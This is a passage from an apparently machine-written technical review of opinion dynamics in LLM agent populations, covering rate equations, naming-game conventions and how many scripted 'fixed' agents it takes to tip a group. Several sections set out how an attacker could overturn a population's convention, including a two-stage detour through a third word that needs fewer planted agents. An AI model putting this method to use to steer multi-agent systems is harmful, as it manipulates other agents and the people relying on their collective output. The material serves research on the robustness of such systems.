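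Suppose that in 100 disagreements between regular agents, 60 change nothing, 5 convert the B-holder and 10 convert the A-holder. Ten leave only the A-holder undecided, 10 only the B-holder, and 5 both. Then φ1 = −0.20 and γ1 = −0.10, and dissent needs a critical mass. If 15 of the unchanged conversations had converted the A-holder instead, γ1 would be +0.05, and at low densities a single dissenter could start a revival. It would take about 700 conversations to distinguish +0.05 from zero with reasonable confidence.

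Nobody appears to have published such a table for LLM agents. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure parts of it, but none of those discussed here reports how often a disagreement leaves an agent undecided.

Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, come closest in method. They gave two copies of an LLM opposing personas, let them talk for ten rounds, and counted how often pairs moved from disagreement to agreement and back. A model with only these two switching rates predicted the share of agreeing pairs with an average error of 7.1 percentage points. Adding one more round of history reduced the error only to 6.3 points. This supports the rate equations' assumption that current opinions are enough to predict what happens next. But the agents had to choose between two options, so none could be undecided, and the two rates don't show which side gave way.

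There is better evidence on how often agents keep their opinions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), pairs of LLM agents debated 50 opinion questions and switched options in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns, though in many turns the agents already agreed. In a separate test, agents switched in 7.7% of cases when their partner had secret instructions to oppose them, compared with 6.4% when it did not. Such low rates slow the population down but don't by themselves protect dissent, because lowering every probability in the model by the same factor leaves all the thresholds unchanged.

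The agents in Qian's debates could also answer "none" if no option fitted, but the switching rates don't separate moves to "none" from moves to another option. Agreement also weakened in some cases without a switch. After pushback, the rating a Qwen model was most likely to give its own earlier position fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. Sorting agents into three categories would not capture this weakening, even though it could make a later switch more likely.

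### Neutral answers in LLM populations

In experiments where the opinion scale has a neutral position, whether agents leave the extremes depends on the model. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, placed 50 agents at each end of a seven-point scale. Agents running on a small Llama model spread out into intermediate positions, mostly on the agreeing side. Agents running on a small Gemma model moved only when the prompt told them what their neighbours thought. Otherwise, they stayed almost evenly split between the extremes for all 100 rounds.

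These results provide limited evidence about neutrality because the experimenters' rule makes it a required step. An agent that accepts an argument moves one step along the scale, so it has to pass through neutral to reach the other side, whether or not the model would have said "undecided" if asked. Cau and colleagues also group neutral agents with those who disagree when they report the rates of change. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of scale, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* describes disagreeing agents turning neutral and then mildly agreeing, but in one Llama setting neutral agents never reached 10% of the population.

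If regular agents yield to one side much more readily than to the other, as the Mistral agents in that experiment did, the class depends on which side the fixed agents take. Fixed agents could win at any density if they agree with the statement, but a lot of dissent could survive if they disagree with it.

Other studies report averages, which can hide what individual agents do. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), opinions converged towards neutral values across several models, networks and recommender systems. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that pairs of agents usually converge on an opinion that varies with the topic and is often the model's default, so it need not be neutral.

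*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) compared groups of ten agents with and without discussion. Without discussion, agents from all five models stayed on their assigned sides for 20 rounds. After discussion, four in ten Claude Opus 5 agents were no longer on their assigned side, while GPT-4.1 agents remained in two separate camps. The measure would count any agent that finished exactly in the middle the same as one that crossed to the other side.

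Undecided agents may also lean toward one side before anyone tries to persuade them. In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) instructed some agents to be neutral about the causes of climate change. On a scale from 0 to 6, where 6 is the strongest support for human causation, these agents averaged 3.86 before the debate and 4.58 after it. Their partners averaged 5.34 at the start, so either persuasion or the model's own view could explain the shift. The shift was stronger with GPT-6 Luna than with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

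In the same study, the researchers measured each agent's opinion in two ways, by asking for a rating and by adding up its accept, reject and ignore replies. The two measures gave the same value only about a third of the time, so an outcome table based on one could put a population in a different class from a table based on the other.

Undecided agents in Colaiori and Castellano's model have no influence, but undecided LLM agents may have some. An agent that sees five others answer "the evidence is unclear" might well give the same answer. Starnini and colleagues describe a three-state model by Mobilia in which the population can reach consensus on any of the three positions, or freeze into a mixture of the two extremes. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* extends its own equations to three or more answers, one of which could be "undecided".

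The agents' starting opinions can matter more than any of these rates. In a pilot for *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026), agents with different personas wrote their own opening opinions. All of them hedged, and every opinion scored exactly 0.00 on a scale from −1 to 1. Nasim and Fay then assigned starting attitudes for the main experiments. They logged every later opinion and treated scores between −0.5 and 0.5 as undecided, so one could count how often agents enter and leave that range. However, the counts wouldn't give the outcomes of single meetings, because each agent reads four others at once.

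If everyone starts undecided except a few agents fixed on A, no agent in the equations ever holds B, so A wins in every class. If 1% of agents are fixed and each meeting has a 40% chance of persuading an undecided agent, A reaches half the population after about a dozen meetings per agent. Dissent can survive only if some agents arrive at B on their own, though one such agent may be enough under rules that favour B in disagreements.

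## Overturning an established convention

A convention is a choice that works because everyone else makes it too, such as which side of the road to drive on. In the models so far, an agent carried only its current opinion from one meeting to the next. Agents that follow a convention usually also remember how their recent attempts to coordinate went, and a long run of successes makes them slow to try anything else. The standard theory of how a fixed minority overturns a convention comes from the naming game.

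### The two-word naming game

Each agent in the naming game keeps a list of words for some object. At every step, a random speaker says a random word from its list to a random hearer. If the word is on the hearer's list, both agents delete all their other words. Otherwise, the hearer adds it. With two words, a regular agent can have only A, only B, or both. An agent with both is in a middle state, like the undecided agents of the previous section, but it still speaks and says each word half the time.

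Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the regular agents that know only A, only B and both, as shares of the whole population. A further share *p* is fixed on A. With one round again equal to as many meetings as there are agents,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -ab + c^2 + ac + \tfrac{3}{2}pc, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -ab + c^2 + bc - pb$$

When an A-only agent and a B-only agent meet, the hearer learns a second word, so each group loses members at the rate *ab*. When two agents that know both words meet, they always communicate successfully and both drop back to one word, which gives the *c*² terms. The *ac* and *bc* terms come from hearers that know both words and drop one after hearing the other. Fixed agents teach A to B-only agents at the rate *pb*. They also make agents that know both words forget B, either by saying A to them or by hearing A from them.

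Now let *s* = *b* + *c*, the share of the population that knows B at all. The second equation then shrinks to $db/dt = s^2 - b$, so in any steady state $b = s^2$. Putting that into the first equation gives, apart from full consensus on A,

$$p = \frac{2(1-s)(s^2+s-1)}{1+s}$$

The right-hand side has a maximum of 0.0979, at *s* ≈ 0.81. If more than 9.8% of the population is fixed on A, consensus on A is the only steady state. For smaller fixed minorities, the table shows where a population that starts on B settles.

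| Density *p* | Know only B | Know both | Regular agents that know only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95.8% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 88.6% | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| 8% | 79.0% | 9.9% | 3.1% |
| 9.8% | 65.0% | 15.6% | 9.6% |

At the critical density, almost two thirds of the population still knows only B, so an observer who tracked the convention's popularity would get little warning.

Jierui Xie and colleagues published this threshold in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011). It is at the low end of theoretical estimates, which range from about 10% to 40% depending on the assumptions. *Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021) cites the same range and argues that much smaller groups may sometimes be enough to overturn a convention.

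### Why the waiting time changes so sharply

Xie and colleagues found that, as in the *q*-voter model, waiting times grow exponentially with population size below the threshold and logarithmically above it.

At a density of 8%, 88.9% of the population knows B in the stable state, and the tipping point is at 72.5%. Reaching the tipping point by chance takes a net loss of about four agents who know B in a population of 24, and about 1,600 in a population of 10,000. Because the population tends on average to restore B, each additional agent that must be lost reduces the chance of reaching the tipping point by a roughly constant factor. If that chance is p in one population, it is therefore about p¹⁰ in a population ten times as large.

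Above the threshold, no stable state keeps the old convention in place. Change is slowest near where that state used to be, but this phase takes the same number of rounds in any large population. After that, the number of agents who still know B falls by a constant factor each round until fewer than one is left. Increasing the population from a thousand agents to a million therefore adds about seven rounds.

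An experiment that stops after a fixed number of rounds can overestimate the critical density. Under the equations above, a large population with 11% of its agents fixed on A takes almost 50 rounds to get close to consensus, while one with 13% takes about 30. An experimenter who stopped after 30 rounds would therefore report a threshold near 13%, a third higher than the true one. In a small population, chance flips to A can instead make the measured threshold too low.

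### The experiment with people

Damon Centola and colleagues tested the idea on people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). Members of ten online groups of 20 to 30 people met in pairs and earned a reward if they chose the same name. Once a group had settled on one name, the researchers added confederates who always used another. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes these confederates as computer bots that made up between 15% and 35% of a group. In every group with less than 25% confederates, very few participants switched. Larger shares of confederates consistently overturned the name. The transition lay between 21% and 25%, a difference of about one person in groups of this size.

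Why would people need 25% when the naming game needs 10%? One likely reason is memory. Centola and colleagues based their prediction on a model in which people choose whatever has the best expected reward given their past interactions. When both names pay equally, that means using the name that most recent partners used. Let *x* be the chance that a random partner says A, and let *f*(*x*) be the chance that A was the more common word among the last *M* partners. In a steady state,

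$$x = p + (1-p)\,f(x)$$

For a memory of three interactions, $f(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$, and the low solution disappears when *p* exceeds 1/9, or 11.1%. This critical density rises to 16.5% with a memory of five and 24.2% with a memory of eleven. An agent with a short memory will sometimes meet two or three fixed agents in quick succession and take A for the usual word. As memory lengthens, this happens less often, and the critical density approaches 50%.

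So even among agents that follow the same simple rule, there was never a single classical number for LLM experiments to confirm.

### Fixed agents among LLMs

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the first such test with language models. At each step, two randomly selected agents each choose a word at the same time. Each earns 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. The prompt lists the agent's last few interactions, including both choices and the points, and asks for the next word. The program shuffles the list of allowed words each time.

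The prompt describes a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and asks the model what Player 1 should pick. It does not mention a population, so an agent that has met five different partners reads a record that looks like a single partner's behaviour. Although the prompt asks the model to think step by step, it also asks for the answer first, and a limit of six tokens leaves room for little else. The experiment therefore measures a quick reaction to a short list of past results.

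Populations of 24 agents choosing among ten possible words formed conventions without any help. Three of the four models reached a shared word within about 15 rounds, and the oldest, Llama-2, took longer. Populations of up to 200 Llama-3 agents also reached consensus.

In the test with fixed agents, Ashery and colleagues allowed only two words, Q and M. They filled every regular agent's memory with successful uses of one word, then added scripted agents that always said the other. They ran three models in populations of 24 agents with a memory of five interactions, and Llama-3 in a population of 48 with a memory of three.

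| Model | Population | Fixed agents needed against M | Fixed agents needed against Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (41.7%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (20.8%) | 5 (20.8%) |
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 (66.7%) | 11 (45.8%) |

These figures are the source of the 2% to 67% range that later papers quote. The 2% is a single fixed agent among 48, in an experiment with three runs. The 67% is 16 fixed agents in a group with eight regular ones, so the fixed agents were the majority. That result mainly shows how strongly Llama-2 tends to repeat a word that has worked before. Llama-2 dates from 2023 and the other three models from 2024.

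Ashery and colleagues counted a flip when 95% of the last 3*N* interactions succeeded, where *N* is the population size. For three of the models, this had to happen within 30 rounds. The success rate alone can't identify a flip in the most striking case, where one agent among 48 is fixed. Only about one meeting in 24 involves that agent, so 95.8% of meetings would succeed even if no other agent had switched. But the researchers also tracked how often agents produced each word, and those frequencies show that the population did switch.

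The percentages are also coarse because the populations are small. One agent is 4.2% of a population of 24, so for Claude, four fixed agents failed to overturn the convention in time and five succeeded. The simple memory rule above has a critical density of 16.5% for a memory of five. Four agents out of 24 are 16.7%, just above that threshold, so a flip would take very long. Claude's result is therefore about what the rule predicts, while the results for Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 are far from its predictions.

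### Strong and weak conventions

A convention is strong if a population that starts with empty memories is more likely to settle on it. In this experiment, M was the strong convention and Q the weak one. All 40 Llama-3.1 populations and all 40 Llama-3 populations chose M, as did 36 of 40 Llama-2 populations. Claude populations chose M in 26 of 40 runs, which could easily be chance. Claude was also the only model for which M and Q took the same number of fixed agents to overturn.

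An individual agent need not start out preferring the strong word. With an empty memory, Llama-3.1 said M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, too close to half to count as a preference. After its first interaction, an agent almost always kept its word if it had matched and switched if it hadn't. It did this nearly equally for both words, so M's share was still close to half. The bias appeared only after a couple of interactions.

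Agents began to favor M at their third choice. After failing twice to match their partners, agents that had tried M and then Q went back to M in 84.8% of cases, while those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q in only 45.1%. Over all the likely histories, M's share of third choices rose to 56.3%. Agents then met M more often, and more of their successes were with M, so the difference grew.

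Ashery and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in a version of Llama-3.1 that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. The model initially chose two random strings about equally often, but after one interaction it chose one 37% of the time and the other 63%. Instruction training therefore can't be the whole cause, although the study doesn't establish what is.

### Consensus that falls to one agent or none

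Two different weaknesses can make a consensus fall to almost nothing, and Ashery and colleagues' experiments contain an example of each.

The Llama-3 population that had settled on Q was in an unstable equilibrium. Left alone, it stayed on Q indefinitely because its agents never tried M, but a single fixed agent that kept saying M switched the whole population to M.

The Llama-3.1 population on Q abandoned it without any fixed agents. The convention was unstable from the start because agents occasionally try the other word. After two successes with Q, a Llama-3.1 agent says M about 1.1% of the time, while the reverse switch, after two successes with M, happens only 0.1% of the time. A round with 24 agents involves 48 choices, so a rate of 1.1% would produce one M about every two rounds. An agent that has had one success with Q and then meets a partner who says M will say M next in 93.6% of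 cases. These rates show how agents can abandon a word that has worked every time so far, though they are for agents that remember only two interactions and may differ with the full memory of five.

Calling this a critical mass of zero is a little misleading, since there was no stable convention to overturn.

### Equations taken from a language model

To study larger populations, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, replaced the live model with a lookup table. An agent remembers up to five interactions, in which it and its partner each used one of two words, so its memory can be in 1,365 different states, including the empty one. The researchers wrote a prompt for every state, took the model's scores for the two allowed words at the position where its answer would appear, and converted them into probabilities.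 A simulated agent then looks up the probabilities for its memory state and draws a word.

The table reproduces the live model's answers well. The 2025 preprint of the same study compared the table with 1,000 live answers from Phi-4, with a memory of three, for each of 64 memory states. Four states differed significantly at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three.

In a very large population, averages are enough. Let $x_k$ be the share of agents in memory state *k*. Then

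$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j - x_k$$

Here $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent in state *i* ends up in state *k* after meeting an agent in state *j*. It is the product of the two agents' probabilities of saying the words that lead to *k*. An agent with a full memory changes state by adding the new pair of words and dropping the oldest. The sum adds all agents that end an interaction in state *k*, including those that started there. The last term subtracts the agents that were in state *k* before interacting.

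A fixed minority fits into the same scheme. If $x_k$ now means a share of the regular agents, and $F_k(i)$ is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to *k* after meeting a fixed agent, then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = (1-p)\sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j + p\sum_i F_k(i)\,x_i - x_k$$

The critical density depends on all the probabilities in the table, so there is no reason to expect it to be the same for different models, or for different words with the same model.

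Even without fixed agents, the equation shows which conventions can last. Consensus on a word is a steady state only if an agent whose memory contains only that word always repeats it. That state is stable if the population returns to it after a few agents deviate. Flint and colleagues tested this with four models on eleven word pairs, such as "man" and "woman". In the preprint's figures, consensus on either word is stable for every pair with GPT-4o and Phi-4. With Llama-3.1, consensus on at least one word is unstable in nine pairs.

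If both conventions are stable, a population that fixed agents have moved from one to the other should keep the new convention after those agents are removed, as with hysteresis in the earlier models. If the new convention is unstable, the population should drift back soon after the removal. These remain predictions, because none of these naming-game studies reports removing the fixed agents.

For one Llama word pair, "less" and "more", consensus on either word is unstable. A large population never settles on one of them, so a minority has no convention to overturn.

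### Larger populations leave less to chance

Small populations often settle on whichever word gets ahead in the first few meetings. In simulations with GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", populations of three agents settled on "African", the strong word, in 59.9% of runs. This rose to 72.0% with ten agents, 98.1% with a hundred, and 100% with a thousand. Early luck averages out in a large population, so small asymmetries in how agents react to their memories determine the outcome.

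The population size at which chance stops mattering varies widely. It is two agents for Llama with the words "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". Size can also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tend to settle on "gay". When Flint and colleagues had agents give short reasons for their choices, bias still grew with population size.

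A test on a few agents can suggest that either convention could win, even though a large deployment of the same model would always settle on one of them. Consensus times fit the classical theory better, since the typical time to agreement grows with the logarithm of population size, as in the naming game.

### Thresholds without the small numbers

In a population of 10,000, one agent is only 0.01% of the total, and a stable convention is practically impossible to overturn by chance. Passaro and colleagues used Flint and colleagues' lookup tables to measure thresholds at this size. The table gives the median thresholds across word pairs when any agent can meet any other. It omits Llama populations that start on "short", which flip with no fixed agents.

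| Model | Against the strong word | Against the weak word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 23.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.7% | 0.2% |

Small populations and short runs therefore do not fully explain the wide spread in thresholds. Llama's two thresholds still differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and about 20 agents out of 10,000 are enough to overturn its typical weak convention. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, whose conventions are all stable in the equations, the median thresholds are between 10% and 29%, roughly in line with the classical models and the human experiment. The thresholds change again on sparse networks.

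The strong word is usually harder to overturn. Displacing it took more fixed agents than displacing the weak word in 34 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, while four were ties and the weak word was harder to displace in the other six. A convention's ability to win from a blank start is related to its resistance once established, but the agents' memories differ in the two cases. Early on, agents have short, mixed histories, whereas a fixed minority faces agents whose memories contain almost nothing but success.

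Smaller, openly available models vary as well. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested eleven of them in populations of 24 agents with fixed minorities, ten possible names and a memory of five. Two models flipped with a minority of 20%, two at 30% and three at 40%. Two did not flip at any minority size up to 40%, and two never formed a convention. No reported threshold fell in the human range of 21% to 25%, but all of them are multiples of 10%. If the tests were 10 points apart, the models that flipped at 30% could have thresholds anywhere between 20% and 30%, which includes the human range.

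Even irrelevant details of the prompt affected the results in this study. Phi-3 agents formed a convention in 90% of runs when a sentence described their persona, and in none when the same information was in a table. Llama-3.1-8B never formed one with the standard persona but always did with a selfish one. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, seven of eight models still agreed every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Some of the apparent coordination had therefore come from agents preferring the same name in the same list. A fixed minority in such a population has to overcome this shared preference as well as the agents' memories, unless it is promoting the preferred name.

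### Could the models have memorised the result?

The naming game is a well-known experiment that probably appears in language models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that this could explain the conventions Ashery and colleagues observed. A model that recognises the game may reproduce the known outcome, and an observer can't tell this apart from real coordination.

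*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that recognising a game doesn't prove that a model imports assumptions about it from training. It adds that the strength and direction of the collective bias vary from model to model, which a shared script would not explain.

The objection is stronger against the formation of conventions than against the thresholds. Anyone familiar with the game knows that players should repeat what worked, and that may be enough to produce agreement. It would be much harder for the agents to reproduce a known threshold, because they see no more than five past interactions and their prompt never mentions a population, so they could not work out that 20% or 30% of the others are fixed. If the models were reproducing the published results, their thresholds should also cluster around 10% or 25%, but they range from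 almost nothing to two thirds.

### Does a tipping point always exist?

For most models and words, a fixed minority must exceed a threshold size to overturn an established convention, as the classical theory predicts. Whether a threshold exists depends on how agents respond, as it did in the models of copying. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) compares several sets of rate equations for this situation, and only some of them have a threshold above zero.

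A population of LLM agents has a threshold for overturning an established convention when agents with a record of success repeat the convention almost without fail and a few deviations from it die out instead of spreading. Both conditions depend on the model and the words, and one can check them from a lookup table before adding any fixed agents. The value of the threshold has to be measured separately for each case. Most measurements so far are for models from 2023 to 2025, so the threshold for a 2026 model could fall anywhere in the measured range or outside it.

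### Going through a third convention

Nearly all these thresholds are for a choice between two words. In September 2026, Flint and colleagues studied larger sets of conventions in *Indirect tipping*. According to a brief description of that work by Passaro and colleagues, additional conventions open indirect routes from one steady state to another, and these routes change how hard an attack is.

An indirect route could require fewer fixed agents. Suppose, as an invented example, that it takes 40% fixed agents to move a population from B directly to A, but only 10% to move it from B to a third word, C, and 15% to move it from C to A. An attacker with 15% can't move the population directly, but can succeed if all its agents say C until the population settles on C, and then all switch to A. These agents are fixed only within each stage, and the attacker has to change their prompts between the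 two.

Such detours are plausible because words differ so much in strength. Moving a population from a very strong word to a very weak one takes a large minority, and two smaller steps down may each take fewer agents. The detour may also fail, because the population could leave C on its own before the second stage begins, perhaps returning to B. Thresholds for separate pairs of words can't show whether a detour would work, since an agent may react differently to the same history when its prompt offers a third word. If a detour does require fewer agents, a system that has passed a test against direct attacks at 30% could still be overturned by half as many.

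## When agents see the whole group and follow the majority

An agent in the naming game learns about the rest of the population one partner at a time, but in a vote or on a shared message board it may see everybody's position at once. De Marzo and colleagues studied the second case, and their theory predicts how many fixed agents it takes to flip a group, based on the answers of individual agents.

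### The experiment

The standard group has 50 agents running on the same model. They take turns choosing between two opinions and have no memory, so each agent can base its choice only on a list of the others' current opinions. Each entry in the list pairs an opinion with a random two-character name. The program draws new names and shuffles the list every time, so no agent can build up a reputation.

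The nine models were Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-5 mini. The researchers turned off reasoning, or set it to its minimum, in models that could reason before answering. Most of the hundred opinion pairs were political, such as "globalism" and "nationalism", but a few were harmless, such as "cats" and "dogs". The prompt contained only these labels, without any arguments.

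For some pairs, the outcome depended on the starting split. Groups running on Gemma 3 27B that began evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on self-identification. When 70% of agents began with biological sex classification, some runs settled on each option, and when 90% did, nearly all runs stayed with it. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups running on the same model moved to renewable energy from every starting split. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B moved towards self-identification from every starting split.

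### Majority force and bias

Let *m* be the share of the group on A minus the share on B, so that it runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues found that nearly all their models and opinion pairs fit one response function for the probability of choosing A:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\}$$

The majority force β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If β is zero, the agent picks at random. With no bias, an agent facing a 60/40 split joins the larger side about 60% of the time if β is 1, much as if it copied a random peer, and 69% of the time if β is 2.

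The bias *h* measures how far the agent leans towards A by itself. A bias of 0.1 has the same effect as moving 5% of the group from B to A before the agent looks.

The curve kept its shape when the sampling temperature (the setting for how random a model's answers are) changed and across five wordings of the prompt. The wording shifted β and *h* somewhat, in some cases enough to change which outcomes were stable. Their values are therefore specific to a combination of model, opinion pair and prompt.

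### When two outcomes are stable

After its turn, an agent's average opinion on the same scale is 2*P*(*m*) − 1, which equals tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]. In a large group where each agent gets about one turn per round,

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \tanh[\beta(m+h)] - m$$

and the steady states satisfy

$$m = \tanh[\beta(m+h)]$$

This is the equation of the Curie–Weiss model, a simple description of a magnet in which each atom tends to point the same way as the average of all the others. In the magnet, β is the inverse of the temperature and *h* is an external magnetic field.

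Without bias, an even split is always a steady state. A small lead *m* becomes about β*m* after everyone has had a turn, so it dies out if β is below 1. If β is above 1, the lead grows, and the group has two stable majorities, one on each side, with the even split as the unstable point between them.

A bias towards A makes the valley on B's side shallower, and a strong enough bias removes it. At that point the valley and the ridge merge, so the two sides of the steady-state equation have the same slope. The slope of the right-hand side is β(1 − *m*²), and setting it to 1 gives *m*² = 1 − 1/β. Putting this back into the equation yields the largest bias at which both outcomes are stable:

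$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

This is 0.14 for β = 1.5, 0.27 for β = 2 and 0.43 for β = 3. The group never has more than two stable states. *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents* (2020) proves the same limit for majority rule with fixed agents on both sides.

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles against its model's bias, whatever the topic, so agents that lean towards cats but agree on dogs would count. Misalignment was possible for more than 60% of opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. It was rarer with the smaller models, whose majority force was weaker. The researchers tested their predictions of which pairs allow misalignment by starting groups with 95% of agents on the opinion the model leans against, using 20 pairs per model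 and ten runs per pair. Groups mostly kept that opinion on pairs predicted to allow misalignment, and returned to the preferred opinion on the others.

Chance can still end a misaligned state, as in the earlier models. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, a group tends to settle near 98.7% or 3.5% support for A, depending on which side of 40% it starts. A misaligned group of 50 would take roughly 20,000 rounds to escape, and a group of 100 would take tens of millions, so both would look permanent in an experiment that runs for a few dozen rounds.

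### Adding fixed agents

Now add *r* fixed agents per regular agent, all on B. Regular agents can't tell them from anyone else in the list, so they respond to the balance of the whole population,

$$M = \frac{m - r}{1 + r}$$

where *m* still describes regular agents only. Their steady state becomes *m* = tanh[β(*M* + *h*)].

In this equation, the fixed agents add a constant pull towards B. They also dilute the list, so one regular agent's change of mind has less effect on the others. The dilution lowers the majority force among regular agents from β to β(1 − *p*), where *p* is the density of fixed agents.

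As before, the tipping point is where a valley and a ridge merge. De Marzo and colleagues derive the critical ratio, which they write as *z*<sub>c</sub>, from this condition:

$$z_c = \beta\,\text{sech}^2[\beta(M_c+h)] - 1$$

Here *M*<sub>c</sub> is the balance of the whole population at the tipping point. Since sech² equals 1 − tanh², and the tanh here is just *m*, the formula reduces to two steps that need only a calculator:

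$$\frac{1}{1-m} - \text{artanh}\,m = \beta(1-h), \qquad z_c = \beta(1-m^2) - 1$$

In this form, *m* is positive for the opinion the group currently holds. The bias *h* is positive if the model leans towards that opinion and negative if it leans towards the fixed agents' opinion.

For β = 2, *h* = 0.1 and a group that agrees on the opinion it prefers, the first equation gives *m* ≈ 0.599 and the second gives *z*<sub>c</sub> ≈ 0.284, which means fixed agents make up 22.1% of the whole population. Fifty regular agents would need 15 fixed agents to tip them. Just before the collapse, 80% of the regular agents still hold the old opinion. Afterwards about 3% do, and this hardly changes when the fixed agents leave. Moving the group back takes only six fixed agents on the other side, a critical ratio of 0.109, because the bias now favors the change.

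The table gives critical densities, as shares of the whole population, for a bias of 0.1 in either direction and for no bias.

| Majority force β | Fixed agents oppose the bias | No bias | Fixed agents share the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15.6% | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 15.9% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 30.1% | 24.3% | 18.6% |
| 5 | 37.8% | 32.4% | 27.0% |

A stronger majority force (a higher β) raises the critical density of fixed agents, because the fixed agents start as a minority and the regular agents follow the majority. Without bias, the critical density approaches 50% as β grows. But once the group has switched, the same force makes the new consensus harder to undo. In a group that starts evenly split, a few fixed agents can decide which side wins.

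These densities assume that every agent appears once in the list the others see. De Marzo and colleagues point out that a minority looks larger than it is when it posts more than its share. If each fixed agent appeared three times in the list, the 22.1% in the example would fall to 8.6%.

### Injecting and removing fixed agents

The two removal experiments from the first section are consistent with this. In the experiment where the group kept its new opinion, 35 fixed agents (41% of the population) promoted "biological sex classification" to agents running on Gemma 3 27B. In the one where the group switched back, 225 fixed agents (82%) promoted non-renewable energy.

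The second result is compatible with a tipping point. At β = 3 and *h* = 0.5, which is outside the region where both outcomes are stable, the same equations give a group that flips when fixed agents exceed 54% of the population and flips back when they fall below about 29%. An attacker could therefore keep control of such a group only by keeping the share of fixed agents above that lower threshold.

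The first result also does not show that 35 agents were necessary. To find the thresholds, De Marzo and colleagues changed the number of fixed agents step by step. They started with 30 on one side, reduced them to zero, built up to 30 on the other side, and then reversed the sequence. For the pair of opinions about gender, the forward and reverse paths were far apart. With the same number of fixed agents, the group could be on either side, depending on where it had been before. The group showed this hysteresis even though no agent remembered anything. Its past could affect it only through its current opinions.

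Across models and opinion pairs, the observed thresholds clustered around the predicted ones. The researchers had fitted β and *h* to the responses of regular agents, so adding fixed agents was a real test of the predictions. It was a fairly easy test because, in a shuffled list with random names, a fixed agent looks exactly like a regular agent with the same opinion. The match shows that the fitted curve is accurate enough to predict group outcomes, but it provides little evidence about fixed agents that others can recognise or that repeat persuasive arguments.

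The sweep stopped at 30 fixed agents, or 37.5% of the population of 80, so it could not detect a higher threshold. With β = 5 and an opposing bias of 0.1, for example, the predicted threshold is 31 agents. The group also had only 50 update steps to settle after each change. If a step means one agent's turn, as it does elsewhere in the paper, each agent answered about once before the next change. A group that responds slowly would then lag behind, making the gap between the two paths look wider than it is.

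Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found hysteresis with a different set-up. Their 30 agents, running on a small Qwen model, decided whether to believe a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. When the researchers raised the share of permanent believers until everyone agreed and then lowered it to zero, the belief survived. Less plausible forecasts took more pressure to establish but still persisted once established. With a Mistral model, a plausible forecast produced no measurable gap between the results as the share rose and as it fell.

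Their agents had more reason to hold on to a belief than De Marzo and colleagues' agents did. The prompt told believers that they already believed the forecast and asked whether to maintain or abandon it. In the adoption prompt, peers who didn't believe the forecast were described as having "not weighed in", so nobody argued for another temperature. Persistence under these conditions is weaker evidence about groups in which dissenters speak up.

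Fixed agents do not always have a lasting effect on an LLM population. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) reports that, in a pairwise game with a memory of five interactions, average behaviour returned towards its original level after the fixed agents were removed.

### Thresholds below 10%

De Marzo and colleagues report that in some cases, fewer than 10% adversarial agents can tip populations of 50 or more. They place these cases deep in the region where both outcomes are stable, but their own formula suggests otherwise. The majority force there is strong and the bias is small, and the table shows thresholds well above 10%.

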